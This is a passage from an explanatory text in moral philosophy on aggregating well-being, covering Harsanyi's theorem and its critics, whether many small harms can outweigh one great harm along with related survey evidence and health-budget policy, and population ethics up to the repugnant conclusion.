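Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) start with a utilitarian, who already adds up well-being, and ask what happens if this person also ranks prospects in the way Harsanyi required. We can see the answer in a simple case. A utilitarian thinks (5, 5), (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, so by expected utility theory a coin toss between the last two is as good as (5, 5) for certain. But if Ann and Bob are both cautious, 5 for certain is a better prospect for each of them than an even chance of 10 or 0. By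 the ex ante Pareto principle, (5, 5) is then better than the toss. This contradicts the utilitarian's ranking. A contradiction also follows if Ann and Bob are both reckless.

Fleurbaey and Mongin give a general proof that the utilities in the classical sum must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Utilitarians who accept Harsanyi's premises must therefore accept Bernoulli's hypothesis. A prioritarian can argue in reverse that if people should be risk-averse about their well-being, nobody can add up well-being and keep all of Harsanyi's premises.

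### Do amounts of well-being come first?

In his objection, Sen assumes that 10 units of well-being are twice as much as 5, regardless of anyone's preferences about gambles. Broome doubts that we have such a concept of well-being. We can tell which of two lives is better for a person, but he thinks we have no clear idea of how much better.

Greaves compares this to moving boxes. Suppose somebody asks whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a door twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length, and no if it means twice the volume. Ordinary talk about size settles which of two cubes is bigger but not what "twice as big" means, so the question has no answer until we choose a meaning.

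Greaves thinks the meaning of "well-being" was probably unsettled in this way before the 1940s, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. Physicists made a similar choice about "mass". In relativity, some of what Newton's followers said about mass is true of rest mass and some is true of relativistic mass. Textbook authors pick one of the two, and nobody accuses them of changing the subject. On this view, Sen and Weymark's point is about words, and Greaves calls it "a semantic storm in a teacup".

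Her argument depends on there being no better measure of amounts of well-being. If well-being is pleasure, and pleasure depends on how fast certain neurons fire, we could count the firings. Or we could ask people to rank changes. Suppose Ann thinks that going from her worst year to an ordinary one would be as great an improvement as going from an ordinary year to her best. The ordinary year is then halfway between the other two in well-being, whatever she thinks about gambles. If she also preferred an ordinary year to an even chance of the best or the worst, her utility would not match her well-being, and Sen's question would have a clear meaning.

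People do make judgements like these. Someone may say that recovering from depression helped them more than a promotion did, without thinking about risk. But it is doubtful that such judgements are precise enough to show that utility is the square root of well-being rather than some other function of it. To that extent, Greaves's view seems plausible. However, if we define amounts of well-being by how good various risks are for a person, summing well-being is right partly by definition, and a utilitarian can no longer present it as a discovery that would have surprised a prioritarian.

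### Weights without comparisons

Sen and Weymark were concerned with amounts of well-being within one person's life, but there is also a dispute about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people. Broome held that it presupposes them, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that they follow from it once we have a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Nebel argues in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) that both are mistaken.

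His key step is to treat Harsanyi's weights as quantities with units of their own. Suppose a courier charges £2 per kilogram and £3 per metre, so a parcel that weighs 4 kilograms and measures 1 metre costs £11 to send. We can add the two charges without comparing kilograms with metres, because each rate converts its measurement into pounds. Similarly, Ann's and Bob's weights could each convert that person's good into overall value, even if there is no fact about whether Ann gains more than Bob.

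If this is right, even a sceptic like Robbins could accept Harsanyi's weighted sum. But he could not say that Ann and Bob count equally, as they do in Bentham's sum. Their weights can't be compared, just as £2 per kilogram is neither more nor less than £3 per metre. And without comparisons of utility between people, we cannot state anonymity, which we needed to make the weights equal.

Karni and Weymark (2024) describe another response, defended by Binmore, that the observer's choices reveal the comparisons. If an observer would give the only banana to Ann, we can infer that it does more for Ann than for Bob. But an observer who dislikes Bob would also give it to Ann. To rule this out, we have to know that the observer is impartial, and it is hard to see how we could check this without comparing Ann's gain with Bob's in some other way.

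### A fair chance

The remaining objections concern the premises. Peter Diamond raised one in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Suppose Ann and Bob would each gain 1 from a single indivisible good. We can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin for it.

If giving a benefit to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, then tossing a coin for it is exactly as good as giving it to Ann. The toss only replaces one outcome with an equally good one in half the cases, and by the independence condition this makes no difference. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. They can accept the ex ante Pareto principle here, since the toss is better for Bob and worse for Ann, but they reject the requirement that the social ranking obey expected utility theory.

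A utilitarian can ask what we should do once the coin has landed in Ann's favour. We are then about to give her the good for certain, so if a toss is better than that, we should toss again, and keep tossing whenever she wins. The natural answer is that Bob has already had his chance. But this answer makes "Ann gets it after a toss" and "Ann gets it outright" different outcomes, and independence does not require us to treat them alike.

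If it is bad for Bob to lose without having had a chance, we should count that in his well-being, and the sum will be higher with the toss. If it isn't bad for Bob or anyone else, the two outcomes are equally good for everyone, and by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. So Diamond's supporters have to give up either expected utility theory or the Pareto principle, unless they think unfairness is always bad for the person who suffers it.

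This is a strong reply, but some people will accept a loss of well-being in order to toss a coin. Suppose Bob would gain 1.1 from the good and Ann only 1. If merely having a chance doesn't benefit either of them, a utilitarian will give the good to Bob without a toss, because tossing would reduce total well-being by 0.05 on average. Someone who would toss anyway thinks that how we treat Ann matters, as well as how well off she ends up.

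### Winning together

Diamond's supporters care about the fairness of people's chances, but others care about the fairness of results and object to a step in the theorem's proof. The proof compares a coin flip in which Ann and Bob win or lose together with a flip in which exactly one of them wins. Each person has the same chances either way, so by the ex ante Pareto principle the two flips are equally good.

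Ex post egalitarians, who judge prospects by the inequality in the outcomes they lead to, prefer the first flip. In that flip the two people win or lose together, so neither can end up worse off than the other, whereas the second flip is certain to leave one of them worse off. Ex ante egalitarians judge prospects by the inequality in people's chances, so they rank the two flips equally.

The table scores three options in three ways. Each winner gains 1, and we measure inequality as half the gap between Ann and Bob.

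| | Ann gets 1 outright | A toss: exactly one gets 1 | A toss: both get 1 or neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante: subtract half the gap between their expected gains | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex post: subtract half the gap that we should expect in the outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The ex post view can also conflict with what is best for everyone. Suppose Ann and Bob can have 4.9 each, or we can toss a coin and give one of them 10 and the other 0. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the toss is the better prospect for each of them, because its expected value is 5. But we know that it will end in (10, 0) or (0, 10), and an egalitarian thinks (4.9, 4.9) is better than either. It seems odd to choose the toss if we would regret it however the coin landed. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue similarly that we should decide as we would with full information, and that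 we should therefore give up the ex ante Pareto principle.

A utilitarian will reply that (4.9, 4.9) is not better than (10, 0), so there would be nothing to regret. The argument from full information can't persuade someone who doesn't already care about equality. Likewise, Harsanyi's theorem can't persuade an egalitarian, who has a reason to reject one of its premises. But the theorem does show that if we care about equality in outcomes, we must sometimes choose a policy that is a worse prospect for everyone.

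Prioritarians who look at outcomes face this problem even when only one person exists. If we take the square root of Ann's well-being in each possible outcome and then average, a certain 4.9 scores 2.2 and an even chance of 10 or 0 scores 1.6. We would have to keep Ann from a gamble that is better for her, although it affects nobody else. An egalitarian has no reason to do this, since there can't be inequality with only one person.

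Utilitarians must say that it makes no difference in itself whether people share the same fate. That seems easier to accept, partly because we sometimes want people to share a fate and sometimes don't. Parents of young children, for example, sometimes take separate flights to make it more likely that at least one of them survives. This is like choosing a coin flip that only one of them can lose over a flip that both can lose. They do it for their children's sake, and a utilitarian can count the children's well-being.

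### The duel

So far everybody has agreed on the probabilities, as Harsanyi assumed. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who may fight a duel at dawn. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to losing (and dying), and 0 to backing out. Each is 85% sure that he will win.

Each man's expected utility from the duel is therefore 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so he prefers it to staying at home. The ex ante Pareto principle, applied to their preferences, implies that the duel is better. But one of them will win and the other will die, so the total is certain to be −4. The two men could not both prefer the duel if they shared the same probabilities, because each would need a better than five in six chance of winning.

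Anyone who adds up the two men's utilities with equal weights must then reject the duel, whatever probabilities they use. With unequal weights, a social ranking can favor the duel, as both men do, only if one man's utility counts far more than the other's. Even if we assume the first man is certain to win, his utility must count more than five times as much as the other's. If we assume he has the 85% chance that he gives himself, it must count more than 41 times as much.

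The problem is general. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, considered a society in which each person maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and the social ranking does the same with its own. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, the social ranking must copy one person's preferences. Under the strong Pareto principle, no social ranking is possible. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, explains that the exceptions are cases in which everybody has the same beliefs, as in Harsanyi's theorem, or the same utilities. Dropping expected utility theory doesn't solve the problem either, since Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, found a similar impossibility for a much wider class of theories.

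Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, first written in 1997, blames the Pareto principle. The duellists agree about what to do but disagree about who will die, and their disagreements happen to cancel out. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Both men may be perfectly rational, but their shared preference doesn't give an observer enough reason to favour the duel, because each man's reason contradicts the other's. Similarly, two neighbours' support for a new road isn't enough reason to favour it if one expects it to bring traffic to the street and the other expects it to take traffic away.

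The objection has less force against versions of the theorem that concern what is good for people instead of what they prefer. If we use the same probabilities for both men, the duel is a bad prospect for at least one of them, so the Pareto principle does not imply that it is better than no duel. But somebody has to choose those probabilities, and people whose own beliefs carry no weight may object that the observer is running their lives.

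Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep people's preferences and restrict the principle, so that unanimity counts only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as they would with a fair coin. This is enough for Harsanyi's proof, so society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. It also implies something they did not assume, that society's probabilities must be a weighted average of individual ones. With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and expects a total utility of −4. They conclude that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, but not that anyone should stop it. Brandl adds conditions, including a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, that make all the weights equal once we have rescaled everybody's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

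People can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem for the restricted principle when people have private information. For example, suppose one of three machines is faulty, and each is equally likely to be. Ann discovers it isn't the first machine, and Bob discovers it isn't the second. Each now gives the third machine a 50% chance of being faulty. Because they agree, the restricted principle applies, and society must rank a repair to the third machine below any equally useful plan that both think has a 60% chance of success. But if they pooled what they know, they would be certain the third machine is faulty. A planner who knew their probabilities could work this out, since Ann gives the first machine no chance of being faulty and Bob gives the second none.

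Gilboa, Schmeidler and Samuelson propose a different restriction. They count a unanimous preference only if everyone could hold the same beliefs and still have that preference. Most ordinary trade meets this condition, since people usually buy and sell because their tastes differ. The duel does not, and neither does any bet that two people make only because each thinks the other is wrong.

### Preferences about other people's lives

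Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy and malice from the sum, but people also have kinder preferences about one another. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, gives the example of a wealthy person who cares about fairness and supports higher taxes on the rich. If the tax passes, this person has less to spend but gets the policy they wanted. Should we count them as better off?

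One worry about saying yes is double counting, which economist Paul Milgrom raised in 1993. Suppose Ann has a thousand friends, and each of them cares about her dinner a hundredth as much as she does. If we add up everyone's preferences, her dinner counts 11 times as much as the same dinner for a hermit. With enough people, preferences about others can outweigh what people want for themselves. Mori reports a 2026 result by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio that if an outcome always ranks higher socially when someone's overall preferences are better satisfied, people's preferences about others determine the social ranking almost entirely.

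Mori starts instead from a principle called individual sovereignty, which says that if two prospects differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as that person does. If Bob likes to gamble and Ann disapproves, society should follow Bob's preference, even if she minds twice as much as he enjoys it, because only his own life is at stake. Mori proves that if society accepts this principle and obeys expected utility theory, its ranking must follow a weighted sum of the utilities people get from their own lives. People's preferences about others can affect only the weights. The proof assumes that each person's concern for others is separate from their concern for themselves, which may fail for a pupil who cares about a school because of who else goes there.

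The principle conflicts with Pareto. Suppose Bob gains 1 from gambling and Ann gains 1 from smoking, and each loses 2 if the other has the habit.

| | Ann's own life | Bob's own life | Ann, all preferences | Bob, all preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their habits | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann and Bob would both prefer that they both gave up their habits, so by the Pareto principle that is better. But under sovereignty it is better that Bob gambles, whatever Ann does, and better that Ann smokes, whatever Bob does, so society must prefer that they both keep their habits. Supporters of sovereignty can say that neither should get to run the other's life, even by a bargain in which both interfere. Opponents can say that a principle meant to respect people here goes against what everyone prefers.

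Mori also shows how to get the weights from people's concern for others, if everybody cares at least a little about everybody else and agrees with each person about what is good for that person. Suppose Ann would give her own utility 8 times the weight of Bob's, Bob would give hers half the weight of his, and Cat would give Ann's twice the weight of Bob's. Society uses the geometric mean of these ratios, the cube root of 8 × ½ × 2, so it gives Ann's utility twice the weight of Bob's. The method doesn't require a common unit of utility. If we tripled all the numbers on Bob's scale, the three ratios would triple, and so would their mean, leaving every decision unchanged.

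But people who care less about others get more weight. If Ann became more selfish and weighted her own utility 64 times as heavily as Bob's, society's ratio would rise from 2 to 4. Harsanyi asked for the preferences people have when they are impartial, and an impartial Ann would not favour herself.

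## Can many small losses outweigh one great loss?

Whatever weights we give Ann and Bob, a weighted sum allows enough small losses to outweigh one great loss. If the television audience is large enough, its annoyance outweighs Jones's hour of electric shocks, and many people reject weighted sums for this reason alone. But we can reach the same conclusion without adding anything up, by moving from one great loss to many small ones in steps that each look reasonable.

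### Ten steps

Suppose either one person will suffer a harm of size 100 or three people will each suffer a harm of size 50. Many people would say the three harms are worse. By similar reasoning, nine harms of 25 are worse than three of 50. Each step triples the number of people and halves what each of them suffers.

| Step | People | Harm to each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 | 100 |
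| 1 | 3 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | 27 | 12.5 | 337.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.25 | 506 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 0.1 | 5,767 |

If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then the last row is worse than the first. That would mean the tiny harms to a football stadium full of people together outweigh the harm to one person who suffers about a thousand times as much as any of them.

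In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) uses ordinary misfortunes to argue that some number of mild headaches is worse than one death. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but hardly anyone thinks that one sprain is worse than billions of headaches. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but some number of sprains is at least as bad. If we continue to worse injuries, we reach one that is worse than a death if enough people suffer it. The conclusion then follows by transitivity. Parfit had explored arguments of this shape in the 1980s.

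### What each view gives up

Utilitarians accept every step and the conclusion. So do prioritarians, though they may need more people. For example, if everyone would otherwise have 100 units of well-being and we add up the square roots of their well-being, three losses of 50 are less bad than one loss of 100, but four are worse. Tripling the number of people is enough at each later step, so the argument ends with 78,732 people instead of 59,049.

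Under leximin and pairwise comparison, the first step is false because the person who loses 100 loses more, and ends up worse off, than anyone who loses 50. Every later step is false for the same reason. Norcross doubts that anyone can honestly believe this about death, since it would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Some philosophers reject only one step. They think harms that prevent a good life differ in kind from harms that don't, and that no number of the lesser harms can outweigh one of the serious ones. Suppose a good life requires 90 units. A loss of 12.5 then takes someone below that level and a loss of 6.25 does not, so the fourth step fails. But this view implies that a loss leaving one person just below 90 is worse than losses leaving a billion people just above it.

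Partial aggregation implies that every step is right, because a harm half the size of another is always serious enough to count against it. It also implies that the conclusion is wrong, because a harm of 0.1 doesn't count against a harm of 100. If we compare the rows two at a time, our rankings therefore form a cycle, as they did with Mann's deaths, injuries and headaches. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Balancing small against large burdens*, denies that this violates transitivity, because he thinks sparing people minor harms is a different option when someone's life is at stake.

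As before, the drawback is that an option we don't take can change which of the others we should take. If we can help only one of the eleven groups, and we keep the cutoff of a tenth, we should help the 27 people who each face a harm of 12.5. If the one person facing 100 turns out not to need help, we should help the 81 people facing 6.25 instead.

### The same steps within one life

Temkin used an argument of this kind against transitivity itself. Imagine a very long life that is worth living but includes two years of excruciating torture. It would be worse to have four years of slightly less intense pain, and worse again to have eight years of pain slightly less intense than that. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than an annoying hangnail, but it lasts for an enormous time. Temkin thinks that each step makes the life worse, but that the life with the hangnail is still better than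 the life with the torture.

Only one person suffers in this example, so the separateness of persons cannot explain why the hangnail seems less bad than the torture. Someone who thinks headaches can't outweigh a death because nobody suffers all the headaches should have no objection to adding up the hangnail pain. If we still refuse to add it up, either small pains never amount to a great one, even within one life, or we are bad at judging such quantities.

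Norcross thinks we are bad at imagining extremely long lives. If it takes 24 steps to get from two years of torture to a hangnail, and the pain lasts twice as long at each step, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years. Two years of torture in such a life is proportionally like 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years, but when we imagine it, we probably think of two years out of our own lives. Temkin replies that fewer steps might be enough, since we can get from red to violet in about twelve small steps of colour, and twelve doublings would make the life only 8,192 years long. Norcross answers that the colour comparison doesn't show how much longer a slightly milder pain must last to be worse.

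Norcross's other objection doesn't depend on large numbers. Temkin suggested that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail could never score more than 1, however long it lasted. But if each life in the series is worse than the one before, the scores must keep rising from 7, so they can never fall to 1. Temkin could say that badness is not a quantity of this kind, but he would then need another explanation of why torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain.

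### Risks and speed limits

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the headaches in only two steps:

- It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.

Suppose five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. One death seems better than this, because we should expect five of them to die. Their facing the risk seems better in turn than each of them having a headache for a day, because many of us would run such a small risk to avoid a day's headache. By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches.

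Defenders of ex ante partial views can reject the first premise, because on these views tiny risks don't count against a certain death. Defenders of ex post views can reject the second, because some of the five million will almost certainly die. Defenders of Francis's mixed view seem committed to both premises, so they would have to deny that the conclusion follows.

Norcross also argues that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many lives a year in the United States, and higher limits mainly save people time. Yet most people do not think the government is obliged to impose the lower limit. Norcross argues that it makes no moral difference that we can't tell who dies because of higher limits. He imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster. Bombing the city without finding out who they are would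 be no better than bombing it after recording their names.

But critics of adding can still accept higher speed limits, because most people who face the extra risk also save time, so a higher limit may be a better prospect for each of them. Jones, by contrast, gets nothing from the football match that could make up for his shocks. People who never travel by car but breathe the fumes or cross the road are more like Jones.

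### What people say

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what most people think, and researchers have tried to find out what that is. Voorhoeve reviewed four earlier studies. In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students how many people we would have to cure of a lesser condition to do as much good as saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 36% named a number for a benign brain tumour that causes severe headaches, but said that no number of small cysts on the hand would be enough. But the question was about the amount of good, and someone can think that curing a billion cysts would do more good than saving the ten people and still think it would be wrong to cure the cysts instead.

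In 1998, Pinto-Prades and Lopez-Nicolas asked 83 Spanish students whether they would rather save ten newborn babies or treat a very large number of people, such as 100,000. Most would save the babies if the others had moderate pain, but not if the others had a much worse condition. The published results give only the majority's choices, so we can't tell how many students gave both answers.

Laura Damschroder and colleagues (2007) surveyed 827 Americans. Asked to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million people of a paralysed foot, 40% always chose the ten. Only 7% always chose the ten when the larger group had paraplegia. Of those who refused to switch, 59% said that no number of people would change their minds. Voorhoeve calculates from this that about a fifth of the participants aggregated partially. He treats this as a minimum, because a paralysed foot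 is not a minor harm.

In the fourth study, Frank Cowell and colleagues (2015) asked 642 British and Norwegian students whether it would be good to raise one poor person's income by a large amount if every rich person lost £1, however many rich people there were. A third said yes but rejected leximin. Some of them may have thought that losing £1 does a rich person no harm at all, and some of the students who said no may have objected to taking the money.

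Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) designed a survey to avoid these problems. They recruited a sample meant to represent the British public and described three conditions: a mildly itchy nail infection, paraplegia and a fatal autoimmune disease. They kept 389 of 446 responses. Most of those they excluded came from people who did not rate the fatal disease as the hardest to live with and the nail infection as the easiest. Participants advised a health service that could pay for only one of two programmes, each of which would fully cure 100 people. Those who chose to cure the fatal disease then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding. They could name a number, say that there was some number but they didn't know it, or say that no number was large enough.

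About 71% of respondents said that no number of nail infections could outweigh 100 deaths, but only 13% said this about cases of paraplegia.

| Answers | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not always put the more severe condition first, even with 100 people on each side | 44% |
| Some number of lesser harms is enough in both cases | 12% |
| Enough cases of paraplegia outweigh the deaths, but no number of nail infections does | 33% |
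| No number is enough in either case | 12% |

Of those who always put the more severe condition first, about a fifth aggregated without limit, and more than half aggregated partially. These figures may include people who saw little difference between paraplegia and the fatal disease. If we count everyone who gave those two conditions equal priority as not putting severity first, the share of partial aggregators falls to 25%.

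Luptakova and Voorhoeve did not expect the 44%. Most of this group gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and curing 100 people of the fatal disease. Some may hold a view like Taurek's, on which we may help the people with paraplegia because they could permissibly help themselves first. Others may simply have refused to choose between patients. Wording also matters. In Damschroder's research, 43% gave equal priority when asked who would benefit more, but only 12% did when reminded that the other group would go untreated.

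Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* reports three experiments in the United States, which recruited 383 people and analysed the answers of 324. In the first experiment, 77 participants compared four conditions in pairs, with ten patients on the more severe side. When the pair was deaths and cysts, 94% said that no number of cysts could outweigh the ten deaths. Overall, 58% said that no number could be enough for some pairs but not others, 39% said this for every pair and 3% never said it.

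Only about 5% of Ubel's students said that no number of brain tumours could match ten deaths, compared with 68% of Kneer and Viehoff's participants. One reason may be that Kneer and Viehoff asked what a hospital manager should do, not how much good each choice would do. Another may be that participants had to either type in a number or tick a box saying that the manager should always save the ten. People who thought some number was enough but didn't know which might have ticked the box. So 39% probably overestimates how many people reject all aggregation.

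The second experiment used a version of Kamm's sore throat case. Sally can save either of two people from a snake bite, and one of them has a husband with a headache that she can also cure. When the headache would last only half an hour, 55% said that Sally should toss a coin. When the husband would have a mild headache every week for the rest of his life without her help, 22% chose the coin toss and 67% said she should save the person whose husband she could help. So most participants shared Kamm's judgement about a trivial harm, which counts against theories on which curing a sore throat can settle whom to save.

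The third experiment tested Voorhoeve's view that a claim counts if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's greater claim. Participants chose between saving one life and saving many people's fingers, and 66% said that no number of fingers could outweigh the life. They then said how much they would have to sacrifice to rescue a stranger from a burning building. If people reason as Voorhoeve suggests, those who let fingers outweigh a life will think they may keep a finger instead of saving the stranger, and the others will think they may not.

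The answers fitted this only loosely. Among people who let the fingers add up, 60% thought the most they had to sacrifice was something less than a finger, compared with 41% of those who didn't let them add up. The correlation between the two answers was weak (0.16) and not statistically significant. Kneer and Viehoff add that these results can't refute Voorhoeve, whose claim is about which permissions people really have, not which ones they think they have.

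### Do we misjudge large numbers?

Utilitarians can accept that most people refuse to let headaches outweigh a death and explain this refusal as a mistake. Parfit and Broome, among others, warn against trusting our intuitions about very large numbers. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. If each extra person seems to matter less than the one before, the felt value of curing cysts might level off below that of saving ten lives, while the felt value of curing brain tumours levels off above it. People would then give the answers that partial aggregation predicts.

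Voorhoeve finds this plausible but poorly supported. Young children, and adults in some Amazonian groups without schooling, place 3 halfway between 0 and 10 on a line, as if numbers got closer together as they grew. But children of about ten who have been to school place 3 correctly, and the adults in these surveys had been to school. Our untrained sense of number also seems roughly logarithmic, and logarithms never level off.

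The last objection seems weak, because a logarithm rises so slowly that it is practically the same as a function that levels off. Suppose the felt importance of curing *n* people of a harm equals the size of the harm multiplied by 1 + log₁₀ *n*. Curing ten people of a harm of 100 then scores 200, as does curing 10,000 people of a harm of 40. To reach 200 with a harm of 0.1, the number of people cured would need to have 2,000 digits. A person who felt this way could reasonably say that no number of people cured of the smallest harm would be enough to match the ten cured of the largest.

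A better objection is that many people also refuse to let small losses outweigh a great one when the numbers are easy to picture. We can imagine a stadium of 59,049 people, each suffering a tiny harm, and most of us would still rather save the one person. Misjudging billions does not explain that preference, although we might also misjudge tens of thousands.

Voorhoeve proposes two ways to test whether people resist aggregation merely because they undervalue large numbers. One is to look for a link between aggregation and self-sacrifice, which a failure to grasp large numbers gives us no reason to expect. Kneer and Viehoff later found this link to be weak. The other is to ask people to choose between one life and a thousand moderate ailments, between those thousand and a million minor ailments, and between the million and the one life. Under partial aggregation, people can choose the thousand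 over the one life, the million over the thousand, and the one life over the million. If they merely undervalue large numbers, they still give each option a fixed value, so their choices can't form a circle like this.

Neither of the newer surveys offered this set of choices. A circle would be evidence against Slovic and Västfjäll's explanation, but it would not show that the judgements are sound. People might ignore a headache next to a death because the contrast makes it hard to notice, as a floodlight makes a candle hard to see.

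### Setting health budgets

Health services face this question when they decide which treatments to fund. Under ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis, they measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of full health, and fund the treatments with the lowest cost per QALY first until the budget runs out. Suppose a mild ailment takes away a thousandth of a QALY each year from age 20 to 80. A patient loses 0.06 QALYs in total, while someone who dies at 20 loses 60, so a thousand cases of the ailment count as much as one death. A Norwegian committee proposed counting a QALY three times as much for people with the largest burdens as for those with the smallest, which would raise the number of cases to 3,000.

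In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for the state's health programme for the poor by cost-effectiveness. Capping teeth ranked above treating life-threatening appendicitis, and the state abandoned the ranking after a public outcry. A prioritarian would say the officials used the wrong weights, but Voorhoeve suggests that many people objected to letting any number of capped teeth outweigh a life.

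The Netherlands tried another approach. In 2018, Zorginstituut Nederland, which advises the government on what basic health insurance should cover, used these limits on cost:

| Burden of the illness, in QALYs a year | Highest acceptable cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | €20,000 |
| 0.41 to 0.7 | €50,000 |
| 0.71 to 1.0 | €80,000 |

According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, people with burdens below 0.1, where the scale starts, have no claim on public money that could pay for life-saving treatment, however many of them there are. Even a million people with a burden of 0.09 would count for nothing. Burdens of 0.1 or more add up across people. If we read the limits as weights, a QALY for someone who would otherwise die counts four times as much as one for someone with a burden of 0.1, and about forty people with a lifelong burden of 0.1 would equal one death at age 20.

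The line is also the same whatever else the money could buy. Voorhoeve thinks it should depend on the competing claims, so he would draw it differently, and in many cases lower. Earlier proposals made exceptions for treatments that prevent worse harm or save money later. Even so, CVZ, the institute's predecessor, warned that to save €1.3 billion by ending coverage of conditions with a low burden, the government would also have to stop paying to treat some fairly serious illnesses.

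It is unclear whether the 0.1 line still applies. Zorginstituut Nederland still considers the burden of an illness when deciding whether care is necessary, but in a letter written after July 2023 it said that it was updating the frameworks for all its criteria. *Herziening Zorgstelsel* (Ministerie van VWS, 2025), a letter the health minister sent to parliament that June, set out plans to screen insured care for treatments that are unnecessary or do not work.

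### What surveys can show about ethics

If philosophers argue that we should reject the sum because it conflicts with common sense, it matters whether it really does. The surveys suggest that it does for trivial harms, and Kneer and Viehoff found no evidence that people's answers depended on how much philosophy they knew. Public opinion also matters to the legitimacy of a health service, which spends public money and, as Oregon found, may be unable to carry out a policy that people find outrageous.

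But a survey can't settle whether a judgement is correct. If the 33% of Luptakova and Voorhoeve's participants who aggregated partially were good evidence for partial aggregation, the 44% who did not always put the more severe condition first would be better evidence against prioritising by severity. Yet almost every theory in this debate accepts that priority. Participants also took only about six minutes on average, and we would want to know their reasons and whether they kept their answers after hearing the objections.

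The surveys also omit most of the argument, because they test whether people think headaches can outweigh deaths but not whether people accept all the small steps that lead from one to the other. Someone who answers both questions may have to change one of their answers or give up transitivity, and counting how many people hold each belief doesn't show which to change.

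## What happens to the sum when the number of people changes

In almost every case so far, the same people exist whatever we choose. Ann and Bob both exist whether the council builds the garden or the skate park, and Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed population. But housing policy, the cost of childcare and climate change affect how many people will live and who they will be.

Total and average well-being rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, but they can disagree when it changes. If a couple with 10 units each have a child who gets 7, the total rises from 20 to 27 and the average falls from 10 to 9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), Sidgwick noticed this and thought utilitarians should want the population to grow until total happiness is as high as possible, even if the average starts falling before then.

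When outcomes contain different numbers of people, the zero on the scale also matters, because adding 10 to everyone's number raises the total more in the outcome with more people. The usual remedy is to let 0 stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so that any life above 0 is worth living.

### The repugnant conclusion

Suppose we can bring about either a thousand people with 100 units each or a million people with 0.2 each.

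| | 1,000 people at 100 | 1,000,000 people at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | **200,000** |
| Average | **100** | 0.2 |
| Total, after subtracting 1 from each person's number | **99,000** | −800,000 |

On the total view, the population of a million is better, although its members' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In his version, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, there is some larger possible population that would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Much smaller populations can give the same result. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, compares ten people with utility 10 each to 101 people with utility 1 each. The larger group has a total of 101, and the smaller group has 100.

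Parfit came to the total view through a case about pregnancy. A woman is ill, and if she conceives now, her child will have a permanent disability. If she waits a few months, she will have a healthy child. Most of us think she should wait, but we can't say this would be better for her child, because a child conceived later would be a different person. So it seems we must compare the two lives without asking whose they are. The simplest way is to prefer the outcome with more of whatever makes life worth living. But the case doesn't favour the total over the average, since she has one child either way.

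Parfit later suggested that no quantity of lesser goods can make up for the loss of the best ones. He imagined a series of larger and larger populations that lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until people have only "muzak and potatoes". If nothing makes up for losing Mozart, the last population contains less well-being than the first, however large it is. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius objected by imagining possible days arranged from excellent to dull, each only slightly worse than the one before. On Parfit's view, somewhere in the series some number of days of one kind must be better than any number of days of the next kind, although the two hardly differ.

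### The average and the critical level

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it makes the value of a new life depend on how well off everyone else is. A new person with 50 units of utility lowers the average if everyone else has 100 and raises it if everyone else has 10. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, a couple would need to know how well off medieval peasants were to judge whether having a child would make the world better.

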